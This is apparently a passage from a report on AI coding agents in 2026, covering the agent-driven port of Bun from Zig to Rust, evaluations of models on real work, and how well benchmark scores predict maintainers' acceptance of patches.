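By the middle of 2026, agents were completing projects far larger than a 17-line fix. In April, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Porting the original 535,496 lines of code took 11 days.

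Sumner supervised up to 64 Claude agents at a time, mostly running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. For each file, one agent translated the code and two others looked for mistakes. When Sumner found a recurring error, he changed the agents' procedure instead of correcting the code by hand. At public prices, the computation would have cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the Rust version has since been widely used. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on it since June 17, and Willison quotes the comment that "barely anyone noticed" the change.

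The port shows that agents can handle a large existing codebase, which contests don't require. But its requirements were unusually clear, because the new program had to behave like the old one. Bun also had a language-independent test suite that made more than a million checks. In both respects, the port was more like a contest problem than an ordinary customer request.

Even this suite missed some mistakes. Every test passed before Sumner merged the new code, but users later encountered some of the 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did). In one, a necessary operation was inside a debugging check that Rust removes from released versions. The team fixed all 19, and the new version also corrected 128 older bugs. The project took 11 days, so it doesn't show how easy the Rust code will be to maintain over several years.

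Performance on less clearly specified work was still uneven in late 2026. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's capability index, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of employees. Most of these tasks are not programming, but they include the unclear requests and human standards that contests omit.

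A high overall score doesn't guarantee good programming either. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering.

### How well each kind of score predicts work

Repository scores partly predict how acceptable a model's patches are to maintainers. In METR's maintainer study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model, passed the tests on 30 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, and maintainers also found the newer model's patches more acceptable. Someone could have relied on the benchmark to choose between models that far apart, but it was a poor guide to choosing between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to how much of a model's output a project could use.

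That evidence is already old, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write much more acceptable code. Both benchmarks that developers used to track this progress turned out to have many faulty tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in AI research, where the relevant abilities are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

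There seems to be no good study of how contest scores relate to everyday software work. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that Codeforces ratings help predict scores on other benchmarks, but none of the studies of merged patches or developers' speed compared its results with contest ratings. Such a comparison would have to account for release date, because newer models are better at both contests and repository tasks.

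A better study would run a few dozen models of similar age in one harness on recent issues from private projects. Maintainers would review the patches without knowing their source, and the models could revise their work after comments, as people do. Researchers could then check whether contest ratings and a general capability score together predict the merge rate better than the capability score alone. If they also recorded how much review each patch needed and how often someone had to repair it over the following year, they would have evidence about maintenance too.
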